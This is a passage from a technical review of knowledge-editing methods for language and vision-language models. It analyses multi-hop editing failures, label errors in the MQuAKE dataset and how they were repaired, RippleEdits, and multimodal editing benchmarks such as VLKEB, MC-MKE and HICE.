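| Skipped edit | Where was the First Lady of the United States born? | The edit changes the president. The model asks who the First Lady is and answers from its own knowledge. |
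| Unrelated edit | What is the capital of the country where *Premam* originated? | MeLLo retrieves an edit about Carnatic music and goes on to ask about Poland. |
| Early stop | In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator? | The system finds no edit about James Watt's employer and gives no answer. |

A wrongly split question and a skipped edit can look alike. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the sub-questions would have led to the right answer before the edit. Asking who the First Lady is and then where she was born would have done so, but asking whether Angri is the correct capital would not.

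Some errors in splitting a question into sub-questions follow simple patterns. *MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that answer without splitting the question, repeat the same sub-question or fail to write the next one. Its method detects these patterns and adds a corrective template to the prompt. On MQuAKE, with GPT-3.5 and one case edited, the templates alone scored 67.9%, compared with 61.3% for PokeMQA.

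MIRAGE's main component decides whether to use the model's memory or the retrieved text at each hop. Used alone, it scored 64.0%, and the two components together scored 68.4%. The paper treats wrong splits as a secondary problem, yet fixing them helped more on this test. The rule for choosing a source may be part of the reason. If an answer doesn't fit its sub-question and the model is confident, MIRAGE uses the model's own answer, which is outdated whenever an edit applies.

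Small error rates add up over a chain. If errors are independent, a 90% success rate per hop gives only 66% over four hops. Even 90% is demanding, because a good sub-question, the right retrieval result and a correct answer would each have to occur about 97% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a small improvement per hop should matter more on longer chains. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports gains over the next-best editor of 6.3% on two-hop questions, 9.4% on three-hop and 15.8% on four-hop. An improvement of 3% per hop would compound to 6%, 9% and 13%. The match is only suggestive, because the test used 200 questions and compared the probabilities of two answers instead of checking the text the model generated.

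### Skipped edits and guided decomposition

Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute skipped edits to sub-questions that are coarser or finer than the stored fact. The First Lady sub-question is too coarse because it covers both the president and the marriage. In another example, the sub-question is too fine. The edit places Los Angeles on the continent of Asia, but PokeMQA generated a sub-question about which state Los Angeles is in, so it did not use the edit.

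A system can retrieve the right edit and still skip a step in the chain. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about the continent where the author of *1984* died. One edit says that George Orwell died in Bucharest, and another moves Bucharest to North America. MeLLo generated a subquestion about which continent Orwell died on, answered "Europe" and retrieved the edit about his death in Bucharest. The model found no contradiction, which is reasonable because the real Bucharest is in Europe. It never generated a subquestion about where Bucharest is, so it missed the second edit.

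Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured recall, the share of the edits needed for a question that the system retrieves while answering it. On 411 four-hop questions with an edit on a middle hop, recall was 47.6% when the system split the question without guidance from stored edits, so it missed just over half of the edits it needed. This is the closest measure they report to how often systems skip edits. The rate of skipping is probably lower, since a wrong answer at an earlier hop can also make the system miss an edit.

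Their system, IRAKE, looks at the memory before it splits the question:

1. It retrieves the three stored edits closest to the whole question.
2. The base model picks the edit that would best guide the next step, or none.
3. IRAKE shows the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Which continent is Los Angeles in?", and the model writes its sub-question with that as a guide.
4. IRAKE searches the memory again with the sub-question and answers it.
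5. The model rewrites the original question to include that answer, and the process repeats.

In the WALL-E example, the rewritten question would name James Watt and later the University of Glasgow, which would make the edit about the university's headquarters much easier to find.

IRAKE also puts a similar solved question in the prompt if it has one. If a guided chain reaches an answer without using any edit, IRAKE returns to an earlier point and tries again without guidance.

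Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested IRAKE on MQuAKE-2002, a subset of MQuAKE without conflicting edits. With all the edits in memory, the systems scored as follows:

| Base model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | PokeMQA | IRAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3 | 17.8 | 36.8 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 34.9 | 38.1 | 44.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.2 | 20.5 | 34.7 | 46.8 |

Guidance from stored edits made the largest difference. Without it, IRAKE's score on Llama fell from 55.2% to 42.1%. On the 411 questions with a middle-hop edit, guidance raised recall from 47.6% to 56.7% and accuracy from 33.1% to 43.8%. Even with guidance, IRAKE missed more than four in ten of the edits it needed for these questions.

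Accuracy was lower, at 50.2%, when the model was shown the edit's answer as well as its question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues think a statement that contradicts the model's knowledge can disrupt its reasoning. Retrieving five candidate edits at the start instead of three also lowered accuracy, to 54.0%. The needed edit was among the candidates more often (67.5% against 58.2%), but the model chose correctly less often.

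IRAKE draws its 500 solved questions from a "training set" of 9,218 cases, which is the size of the whole MQuAKE-CF dataset, so they may include a few test questions. Overlap can't explain the main result, because IRAKE still scored 51.6% without any solved questions. IRAKE's extra steps also make it slower, at 14.6 seconds per case compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA.

A stronger base model didn't guarantee a better score. GPT-4o-mini picked out more of the needed edits than Llama (62.6% against 55.8%) but answered fewer questions correctly. Its outputs also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "Is Angri the correct capital?" MQuAKE-CF's edits are false, so they conflict with a well-informed model's knowledge. Real corrections might raise less doubt, although a comparison of three models can't establish that doubt caused the lower accuracy.

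### Chains that stop at an unedited fact

Most chains contain unedited facts. Of the 354 groups of MQuAKE-CF questions that Singh counted, 277 had exactly one edit in a chain of two or three hops. The first version of INLAY's multi-hop loop did not handle these unedited facts. It searched the edit memory at every hop and stopped without an answer if it found nothing.

That loop scored 5.0%, while a single attempt at the whole question scored 22.5%. In every failure Singh sampled, the loop had produced no answer. Singh then changed one rule: when the search found no edit, the base model answered that hop from its own knowledge and the chain continued. Accuracy on the same questions rose to 47.5%.

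All three percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a sample of perhaps 40 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Singh reports that the improvement also held in larger runs. MeLLo had already avoided this mistake because its model gives a tentative answer before checking the memory.

With this change, the loop can avoid the *Premam* mistake by rejecting an edit, then continue answering the question instead of stopping early.

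### Errors in the MQuAKE dataset

Conflicts like the one over Kamal Haasan's citizenship can also make the answers to edited cases wrong, because most experiments store the edits from many cases in one memory. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported this problem in 2024, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues published a full audit at the ICLR conference in 2025.

One pair of cases in the audit involves Helsinki. In the first, the question is who created the official language of the city where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked. The edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, so the new answer is J. R. R. Tolkien. In the second, the question is who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters, which is also Helsinki. This edit changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare, who is the dataset's answer.

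With both edits in memory, a system that follows them correctly will also answer "Tolkien" to the second question, because Finnish is no longer Helsinki's language. The test marks that answer wrong. A system that missed the edit about Black Speech but found the one about Finnish would be marked right.

How many cases this affects depends on how many the tester edits and which ones count towards the score:

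| Dataset | Cases edited | Edited cases with a broken answer | Unedited cases with a broken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF, 3,000 cases | 100 | 14 | 2,013 (67%) |
| MQuAKE-CF, 3,000 cases | 1,000 | 265 | 1,772 (59%) |
| MQuAKE-CF, 3,000 cases | 3,000 | 998 (33%) | 0 |
| MQuAKE-T, 1,868 cases | 100 | – | 1,421 (76%) |

The percentages are shares of all the cases in each dataset. The figures of 67% and 76% don't apply to most published scores, because Zhong, Wu and colleagues and most later researchers scored only the edited cases. With 100 cases edited, conflicts affected only 14 of the scored answers. The 998 broken answers are a more serious problem for the published results, because they affect the setting with the fullest memory, which is supposed to be the hardest test of retrieval.

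The audit also found 672 cases in which all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three phrasings mention only Mohler's religion. If an edit changes his employer, the expected answer changes too, but a system can't tell from the question that it needs to look up the employer.

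Direct contradictions between cases are rare. One case changes the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo, and two others change it to Fiat. Four of the 3,000 cases are exact duplicates.

Wang, Chen and colleagues deleted the 998 broken cases to produce MQuAKE-2002. On GPT-3.5 with all edits stored, DeepEdit scored 38.0% on the original 3,000 cases and 53.7% on the remaining 2,002, while MeLLo rose from 20.0% to 25.1%. Some of that increase comes from easier questions, because the deletions removed 589 of the 1,000 four-hop cases but only 34 of the two-hop ones.

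*MQuAKE-Remastered* keeps those cases and hides the conflicting edits instead. Zhong, Lu and colleagues also had a large Llama model rewrite the incomplete questions. Hiding edits doesn't work for methods that change the model's weights, because the edits are already in the weights. For these methods, the dataset includes a separate set of 6,334 cases that don't conflict.

The replacement subset that Zhong, Wu and colleagues released in 2024 still has 633 incomplete questions. Some researchers continue to use the original data. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a test on all 3,000 MQuAKE-CF entries without mentioning any repair to the data. MIRAGE's results for MeLLo on Llama 2 7B match those from the older subset.

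### GWalk and the scores on repaired data

Zhong, Lu and colleagues built GWalk as a simple system to compare with existing ones. Its memory is a graph that contains only the edits. Take the question "What is the official language of the country where Karl Alvarez holds citizenship?" GWalk answers it as follows:

1. It extracts the starting subject, Karl Alvarez.
2. The model lists the relations to follow, which are citizenship and official language.
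3. GWalk looks for Karl Alvarez in the graph and, if it finds him, for an edge that matches "citizenship". Both matches have to pass a similarity threshold.
4. If both do, GWalk uses the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers from its own knowledge.
5. That answer becomes the next subject, and GWalk repeats the search with "official language".

This design addresses three of the four failures. Short relation names are more likely than full sub-questions to match the stored edits. The two-part search filters out edits about other subjects. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, MeLLo retrieved an edit about the head of CBS Corporation, while GWalk found the stored edit about Twitter. The chain also continues when the graph has no matching edit. GWalk still depends on the model to split the question correctly.

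With all 3,000 repaired cases edited, the scores were:

| Base model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.8 | below 1 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9 | below 1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 9.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 | 5.4 | 66.7 |

DeepEdit beat MeLLo on every model in its own paper, but here it lost to MeLLo on three of the five models. DeepEdit has the model write one reasoning step at a time, retrieves edits close to that step, and uses the same model to check each candidate for repetition, coherence, conflict with the edits and relevance. The model must therefore be able to follow several different prompts. Zhong, Lu and colleagues think the scores fell below 1% where they did because the models didn't follow the required format.

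The new order therefore has more to do with the base models than with the repairs. The effect of the repairs is clearer when both systems use the same model. With Vicuna, 1,000 cases edited and all 3,000 scored, MeLLo went from 14.4% on the original data to 14.6% on the repaired data, and GWalk from 36.1% to 57.4%. The repairs kept the two systems in the same order but nearly doubled the gap between them, because wrong labels lower a system's score much more when it usually uses edits correctly than when it rarely does.

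The repairs seem to have done more than correct labels, though. On Llama 3.1 with all cases edited, hiding the conflicting edits raised GWalk's score from 39.6% to 71.4%. If only the 998 broken cases had changed, GWalk would have to get about 96% of them right after the repair, compared with 59% of the others, which is implausible because the broken cases have longer chains. With 100 cases edited, the score on edited cases rose by 32 points, although conflicts affected only 14 of them. Zhong, Lu and colleagues don't explain the extra gain, so the total gain doesn't precisely measure how much the bad labels had lowered the score.

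Some systems may also have benefited from features specific to MQuAKE. RAE and the knowledge-graph editor GLAME both draw on Wikidata, the source of MQuAKE's chains. PokeMQA trained its components on the 6,218 MQuAKE-CF cases outside the usual test set, which draw on the same 37 relations as the test cases. Zhong, Lu and colleagues say it is not yet confirmed whether these choices gave the systems an unfair advantage.

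Their own results suggest that PokeMQA's training didn't transfer well. On the 6,334 non-conflicting cases with Vicuna, PokeMQA scored 30.8% on edited cases from the training portion and 3.3% on those from the test portion. The test portion is harder, since GWalk, which doesn't train on either, also dropped from 62.1% to 44.6%, but PokeMQA's drop was much larger.

Each of the 429 questions in MQuAKE-hard, another dataset from the DeepEdit paper, has four hops and four edits, so every hop uses an edit. DeepEdit ranks valid edits above the model's own knowledge, which is always the right preference on this dataset. With GPT-3.5, it scored higher on MQuAKE-hard (48.0%) than on the ordinary 3,000 cases (38.0%).

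GWalk probably also benefits from MQuAKE's structure, because the dataset's questions began as lists of relations and GWalk turns them back into such lists. Zhong, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions don't have this form. Their example is a question about which actor in a Marvel film has a first name and surname with the same initial, a fact that no ordinary knowledge graph stores as a single relation.

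### RippleEdits

MQuAKE tests only the answer at the end of a chain. RippleEdits covers more of an edit's ripple effect, which *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* defines as the other facts that a model must add, change or delete to be consistent with the edit. The benchmark has about 5,000 edits and tests facts within two hops of each one.

In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

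| Criterion | Example question | Should the edit affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
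| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson a sibling of Prince? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The two compositional criteria place the edit at different points in the chain. In Compositionality I, the system applies the edit first and then needs a fact about the new object. In Compositionality II, the system must work out that the founder of Paisley Park Records is Prince, whom the question doesn't name, before it can apply the edit. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on these two criteria.

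Weight editors have particular trouble when the edit comes second. In a test of 100 edits about well-known subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports accuracies of 26% to 50% on Compositionality I for three weight editors, and zero for all three on Compositionality II. Prompt-based systems did much better in a test by Zhong, Lu and colleagues on Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Edit at the first hop | Edit at the second hop |
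|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| Edit placed in the prompt | 85.1 | 67.6 |
| MeLLo | 45.1 | 77.1 |
| GWalk | 85.7 | 81.8 |

The memory held only one edit at a time. Zhong, Lu and colleagues also tested storing many edits together, using Llama 3 8B instead. On the same set of popular subjects, GWalk scored 79.0% and 66.9%, and MeLLo scored 35.1% and 40.3%.

Comparisons of editing methods on RippleEdits can mislead because the official protocol scores only edits that pass an initial check. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, depending on the method and model. A method whose edits mostly fail this check may therefore get its score from a few easy ones.

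Singh's 2026 comparison avoids this by testing each method on the same 100 edits. The full results separate propagation, meaning accuracy on the edit's consequences, from preservation, meaning accuracy on facts that should not change:

| Method | GPT-J: overall | GPT-J: propagation | GPT-J: preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: overall | Qwen2.5-7B: propagation | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
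| No edit | 0.0740 | 0.026 | 0.170 | 0.1522 | 0.043 | 0.372 |
| RAG | 0.3964 | 0.457 | 0.276 | 0.4381 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| WISE | 0.3425 | 0.477 | 0.073 | 0.1421 | 0.051 | 0.325 |
| INLAY | 0.2253 | 0.313 | 0.051 | 0.2871 | 0.346 | 0.170 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.1409 | 0.170 | 0.082 | 0.1683 | 0.206 | 0.093 |
| ROME | 0.1314 | 0.166 | 0.063 | 0.1453 | 0.165 | 0.107 |

On GPT-J, RAG's lead over WISE came entirely from preservation, since WISE was slightly better at propagation. The overall score in effect counts propagation twice as much as preservation, so equal weights would have widened RAG's lead. WISE also had a harder task, because its edits accumulated while the other methods handled one edit at a time.

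Only RAG kept preservation at or above the unedited model's level on both models. INLAY and the two weight editors, ROME and AlphaEdit, reduced it sharply. INLAY outputs a stored answer when its gate opens, so if it wrongly matches a question about Prince's mother to a stored edit, it gives the name of a sibling. With RAG, the model can still read the question and ignore the edit.

Missing knowledge partly explains why RAG scored below half overall, even though it didn't have to search a large memory. Both models got most of the preservation questions wrong before any editing, so many wrong answers have nothing to do with the edit. For example, a model that doesn't know Prince founded Paisley Park Records can't apply an edit about Prince to a question about the label's founder. RAG's low score is therefore weak evidence that models can't combine an edit with facts they do know.

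### Failures of the methods and failures of the tests

The failures most clearly caused by the methods are INLAY's early stops and MeLLo's use of unrelated edits. In both cases the question was clear, the expected answer was correct, and a different lookup rule solved the problem. MeLLo's low score also barely changed when Zhong, Lu and colleagues repaired the data, so errors in the dataset don't explain it.

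The conflicts between cases are flaws in the test. They can make a system that applies every edit score lower than one that misses an edit, and they distort scores more as more edits are stored. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy with a larger memory in older MQuAKE results therefore comes from faulty labels. On the repaired data, GWalk's accuracy on edited cases with Llama 3.1 was 69.0% with 100 cases edited and 71.5% with 3,000.

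The cause of skipped edits is harder to identify. IRAKE's results come from data without conflicting edits, and guidance from the stored edits improved them considerably, so much of the problem lies in how systems split questions. But MQuAKE-2002 still contains incomplete questions, and a system that takes one of them literally will seem to skip an edit.

One of DeepEdit's examples may be of this kind. The question is which country the sport that Tyronn Lue specialised in comes from. Lue is a former basketball player, and the edit makes him a flanker, a position that the expected chain connects to cricket. MeLLo answered "basketball", retrieved the edit and did not flag a contradiction. Wang, Chen and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, but the question never mentions a playing position, so a person given the same question and edit could easily have made the same choice.

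## Do stored edits carry between images and text?

Stored edits can carry between images and text, but a system that searches its memory by wording alone also applies them to the wrong pictures. The first memory-based editors for vision-language models did this, and a single edit changed the model's answers to almost every question about an unrelated picture. Newer editors also compare the pictures, which prevents most of these errors on the usual tests. Questions that depend on both a correction about a picture and a correction to a fact are still harder.

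A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the question and generates the answer. An error in either part can cause a wrong answer.

### Correcting what the model recognises or what it knows

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, split a fact about a picture into two links. One connects the image $i$ to the entity $e$ that it shows. The other is an ordinary fact $(s, r, o)$ about that entity. Joined together, they connect the image to the final answer:

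$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o)$$

Suppose a user supplies a photograph of Lionel Messi and asks which club he plays for. The right answer is Inter Miami. A model that answers "Liverpool" because it mistakes Messi for Alexis Mac Allister needs a visual edit, (photograph, Mac Allister → Messi). A model that recognises Messi but answers "Paris Saint-Germain", his old club, needs a textual edit, (Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami).

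The two edits should affect different questions:

| Test | After the visual edit | After the textual edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph: who is this? | Changes to Messi | Stays Messi |
| Edited photograph: which club does he play for? | Changes to Inter Miami | Changes to Inter Miami |
| New photograph of Messi: which club does he play for? | Inter Miami | Changes to Inter Miami |
| No photograph: which club does Messi play for? | Stays Inter Miami | Changes to Inter Miami |
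| Photograph of Mac Allister: who is this? | Stays Mac Allister | Stays Mac Allister |
| Photograph of the Eiffel Tower: which city is this? | Stays Paris | Stays Paris |

A test that asks only about the edited photograph can miss a bad edit. Zhang and colleagues point out that an editor could fix the "Liverpool" answer by recording that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. The model would then give the right club for the photograph, but it would still mistake Messi for Mac Allister and would now be wrong about Mac Allister's club.

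### Matching on text alone

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, built MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing multimodal models. Each edit corrects a model's wrong description of a picture or wrong answer to a question about one. To test generalisation, they had a language model reword the questions and an image generator draw new versions of the pictures. To test locality, they used text-only questions from one dataset and questions about unrelated pictures from another.

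They carried SERAC and IKE over from text with few changes. SERAC kept its scope classifier and counterfactual model, and IKE kept its retrieved demonstrations. On the question-answering task, with exact matches for the first two scores, the results were:

| Base model | Editor | Edited question | Rephrasings | Unrelated text | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (3.8B) | IKE | 99.7 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
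| BLIP-2 (3.8B) | SERAC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 2.9 |
| BLIP-2 (3.8B) | MEND | 98.5 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7.3B) | IKE | 100.0 | 94.4 | 50.3 | 3.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7.3B) | SERAC | 99.9 | 92.6 | 99.9 | 5.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7.3B) | MEND | 96.2 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 81.1 |

SERAC and IKE applied the edits almost perfectly and then changed about 95% or more of the answers about unrelated pictures. MEND, a weight editor, left most of those answers alone, so the test was not impossible. (MEND worked well only on the language part of the model. When Cheng and colleagues used it on BLIP-2's vision part instead, its success on the edited questions fell from 99.4% to 65.2%.)

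IKE fails because it puts the edit in front of every question. SERAC has a classifier that should have rejected the unrelated pictures. Cheng and colleagues blame the lack of any constraint on image locality. If SERAC's training contained no unrelated pictures to reject, its classifier may have learned to accept anything worded like a question about a picture.

Better training can't fully solve this for a classifier that reads only text. "Who is the person in the picture?" has the same wording whether the picture shows Messi or Mac Allister, so the classifier has to give both cases the same score and apply the Messi edit to both or neither.

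### VLKEB: using the corrected identity

*VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the test harder in two ways. Its out-of-scope pictures resemble the edited ones and come with similar questions. It also adds a portability test. For example, if an edit makes the model identify a picture of Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo, the model should also say that the person in the picture plays in Saudi Arabia.

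The benchmark has 8,174 edits, of which 3,174 are for testing, and uses real photographs from a knowledge graph instead of generated ones. With one edit at a time, all the editors scored well on the edited question. They differed much more on the other measures:

| Base model | IKE: portability | SERAC: portability | MEND: portability | IKE: unrelated images | SERAC: unrelated images | MEND: unrelated images |
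|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 44.2 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 89.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 40.1 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 90.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 58.0 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 10.5 | 0.8 | 78.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 64.8 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 90.5 |

IKE beat SERAC on portability with every model, by 5 to 29 points. It also had the best portability of any editor on every model except mPLUG-Owl2, where fine-tuning the vision part reached 74.1%. SERAC averaged 39.2%. Huang and colleagues report an average of 36.8% for unedited models, which can predict some of the answer's tokens from the wording of the question. If both averages cover the same models, SERAC improved portability by only 2.4 points.

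Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between IKE and SERAC to the number of demonstrations. SERAC adds only the edit to the question, so they think it works like IKE with a single demonstration. That is plausible, but IKE and SERAC also use different models to write the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Portability fell for nearly every model and editor as chains grew from one hop to four. IKE again held up best.

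In a follow-up experiment, Huang and colleagues added a second edit containing the fact needed for the portability question, such as where Ronaldo plays. SERAC's portability on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 45.0% to 72.8%, but the improvement was misleading. The researchers checked what SERAC had retrieved and found that some portability questions now matched the second edit, which contained the answer, so SERAC could answer "Saudi Arabia" without using the edit that identified the man in the picture as Ronaldo. They call this a "cheat sheet".

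They also applied edits one after another. SERAC retained earlier edits, but it retrieved more wrong ones for reworded questions as its memory filled. MEND failed completely, producing invalid numbers after about 14 edits on MiniGPT-4, 20 on LLaVA and 50 on BLIP-2. Its good locality after one edit is therefore little help to a system that must handle many successive corrections. They left out IKE because it needs the relevant edit supplied with each question.

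### MC-MKE: does the picture agree with the text?

MC-MKE measures consistency, meaning whether an edit made through one link gives the right answer when a question involves the other. Its 2,884 test edits come in three forms:

- A visual edit changes who or what the model recognises. The test then asks for a fact about the thing in the picture.
- A textual edit changes a fact about a named entity. The test then asks for that fact with a picture in place of the name.
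- A combined edit changes the answer to a question about a picture, with extra information showing that the fact has changed and not the identity. The test then asks about the entity by name, with no informative picture.

Here SERAC and IKE change places depending on the edit:

| Edit | InstructBLIP: IKE | InstructBLIP: SERAC | MiniGPT-v2: IKE | MiniGPT-v2: SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 49.1 | 9.1 | 60.6 | 8.7 |
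| Textual | 73.7 | 90.4 | 21.2 | 91.2 |
| Combined | 48.2 | 86.5 | 21.5 | 84.3 |

Much of this comes from how the test works. After a textual or combined edit, the correct answer to the consistency question is the same as the answer in the edit. If the edited fact is that Messi plays for Inter Miami, the correct test answer is also "Inter Miami", so a model that has merely learned to repeat its new answer will pass. After a visual edit, the answers differ, because the answer in the edit is "Messi" and the correct test answer is "Inter Miami". SERAC's score collapses on visual edits, which suggests that its high scores on the other two types come largely from repetition.

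The way Zhang and colleagues built SERAC supports this reading. For its counterfactual model, they fine-tuned the language part of the base model on the edits, and SERAC's consistency scores are identical to those of plain fine-tuning in all six comparisons. Either the classifier accepted every consistency question or it was not used in that test. Zhang and colleagues warn that high consistency on textual and combined edits may come from overfitting, and they treat the visual edits as the more informative test.

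### Why the benchmarks disagree about SERAC and IKE

SERAC preserved at most 4.5% of answers about unrelated pictures in VLKEB, but in MC-MKE it preserved 84% to 88% after visual edits and 97% to 99% after combined ones. The two benchmarks tested rather different versions of SERAC. The scope classifier in VLKEB was a BERT model that read only the question, while the one in MC-MKE used features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, so it could take account of what the picture showed.

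The tests also differ, since VLKEB chose out-of-scope pictures and questions that resemble the edited ones, whereas MC-MKE picked unrelated entities at random. Nobody has run both classifiers on both sets of pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the classifier and how much from MC-MKE's easier test.

MC-MKE also changed IKE, removing its demonstrations because many of the models couldn't handle several images in one prompt. This reduced IKE to a plain prompt containing the edit, which probably explains why it got only 68% of the edited visual questions right on InstructBLIP and 48% on MiniGPT-v2, after scoring at least 99% in VLKEB.

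Even so, IKE did better than SERAC in both VLKEB and MC-MKE when a visual edit should lead to a new fact about the thing in the picture. In MC-MKE, IKE did better without any demonstrations, which counts against the idea that SERAC trails in VLKEB only because it has too few demonstrations. The model that generates the answer probably matters too.

MC-MKE also shows that SERAC can fail on reworded questions when its classifier uses the picture. After combined edits to InstructBLIP, plain fine-tuning answered 81.9% of reworded questions correctly, while SERAC, whose classifier passes questions to a similarly fine-tuned model, answered only 26.0%. The classifier must have rejected most of the rewordings, although SERAC still answered 91.5% of the questions with new pictures correctly.

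### Gestures, pets and other knowledge that is not a name

Most of these tests require a model to put a different name to a picture. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MMKE-Bench* that this leaves out much of what people would want to correct. Their benchmark has 2,940 pieces of knowledge written as ordinary descriptions, with 8,363 images. It covers entities, actions and their meanings (such as referees' signals), and personal information (such as a user's relationship with a particular toy or pet).

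In one example, the edit replaces the picture of an assistant referee's offside signal with one of the substitution signal. It also changes the rule so that play restarts from the penalty spot instead of the place of the offence. Some questions then refer to the signal by name, and others only as "the gesture in the image".

Du and colleagues tested five editing methods on three models. No method did best on every measure, and visual knowledge and user-specific knowledge were harder to edit than other kinds. Newer models were better at stating and applying the edited knowledge. The edits change the picture and the description together, so a wrong answer about a gesture may mean either that the model didn't recognise the gesture or that it didn't learn the new rule.

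### ComprehendEdit and HICE

In *ComprehendEdit*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2024) object that earlier benchmarks test locality only on questions from other datasets. An edit about a bird might not change the answers to those questions but still damage the model's answer to a question about a gorilla from the same dataset. Their benchmark has 17,932 examples covering eight tasks, including counting objects, reading text and judging where things are.

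For each edit $s$, they divide other questions from the same dataset into those the model originally got wrong, $D_{KGI}(s)$, and those it got right, $D_{KPI}(s)$. The Knowledge Generalization Index (KGI) is the share of the first set that the edited model now answers correctly. The Knowledge Preservation Index (KPI) is the share of the second set that it still answers correctly:

$$\mathrm{KGI} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{(i',x',y') \in D_{KGI}(s)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f_e(i',x') = y'\}$$

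$$\mathrm{KPI} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{(i',x',y') \in D_{KPI}(s)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f_e(i',x') = y'\}$$

To save time, they test only the questions most similar and least similar to the edit, judged by picture or by wording.

KPI is a sensible addition because it detects damage close to the edit. KGI is harder to interpret. If a model mistakes a parrot for an eagle, there is no reason to expect that correcting the mistake will help it count chairs in another picture. Most of the questions in $D_{KGI}(s)$ are outside the edit's scope, so a perfectly precise edit could score close to zero. An editor that puts solved examples in the prompt may raise KGI just by making the model better at the task.

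Ma and colleagues also built an editor, HICE (Hierarchical In-Context Editing), which adds a scope decision to IKE. It works as follows:

1. A small sentence encoder turns the question into a vector, and a fixed random matrix expands it to 10,000 dimensions.
2. A linear classifier, fitted in one step by penalised least squares, predicts whether the question belongs to the edited domain.
3. HICE also compares the question with a stored list of unrelated questions that are hard to classify. If it is too close to one of them, the base model answers alone.
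4. Otherwise, HICE retrieves 16 similar demonstrations and puts them in the prompt with the edit.

Adding the parts separately to MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's question-answering task gave these scores:

| Version | Edited question | Rephrasings | Unrelated text | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved demonstrations | 75.9 | 15.4 | 98.1 | 37.6 |
| With demonstrations | 95.6 | 91.8 | 97.8 | 36.0 |
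| With demonstrations and random expansion | 95.9 | 92.3 | 99.6 | 52.6 |
| With demonstrations and hard questions | 92.5 | 90.1 | 97.8 | 77.8 |
| Full HICE | 93.2 | 90.4 | 99.6 | 81.6 |

The demonstrations taught the model to apply the edit to rewordings, and the list of hard questions did most to keep the edit from changing answers about unrelated pictures. HICE's gain on those pictures is large compared with IKE's score of 3.7% on MiniGPT-4.

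But HICE decides whether an edit applies from the question's text alone. It can raise its score on MMEdit because the unrelated pictures come with questions from a different dataset, and a text classifier can learn to recognise those questions. It could not distinguish two photographs with the same question, which is much closer to what VLKEB tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on text alone has inherent limits when the question depends on the picture.

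### Searching the memory with the picture

VICE, the editor in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, uses the picture both to find an edit and to apply it. CLIP turns the picture and question into features, and a small trained network $h$ maps these to a vector $\mathbf{z}$. The network learns to place rewordings and new pictures near the edit they belong to and to push unrelated questions away from every edit. VICE then finds the closest stored edit $m$ and applies it if

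$$\rho = \max_m \mathbf{z}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_m \geq 0.65$$

If no edit passes, the base model answers alone.

When an edit passes, VICE builds a prompt much like IKE's, but with two extra kinds of demonstration that show when a new picture should and should not get the edited answer. Each demonstration also starts with a short written summary of the relevant part of its picture, so the picture itself can be left out. The base model can write these summaries, so VICE doesn't need a stronger model.

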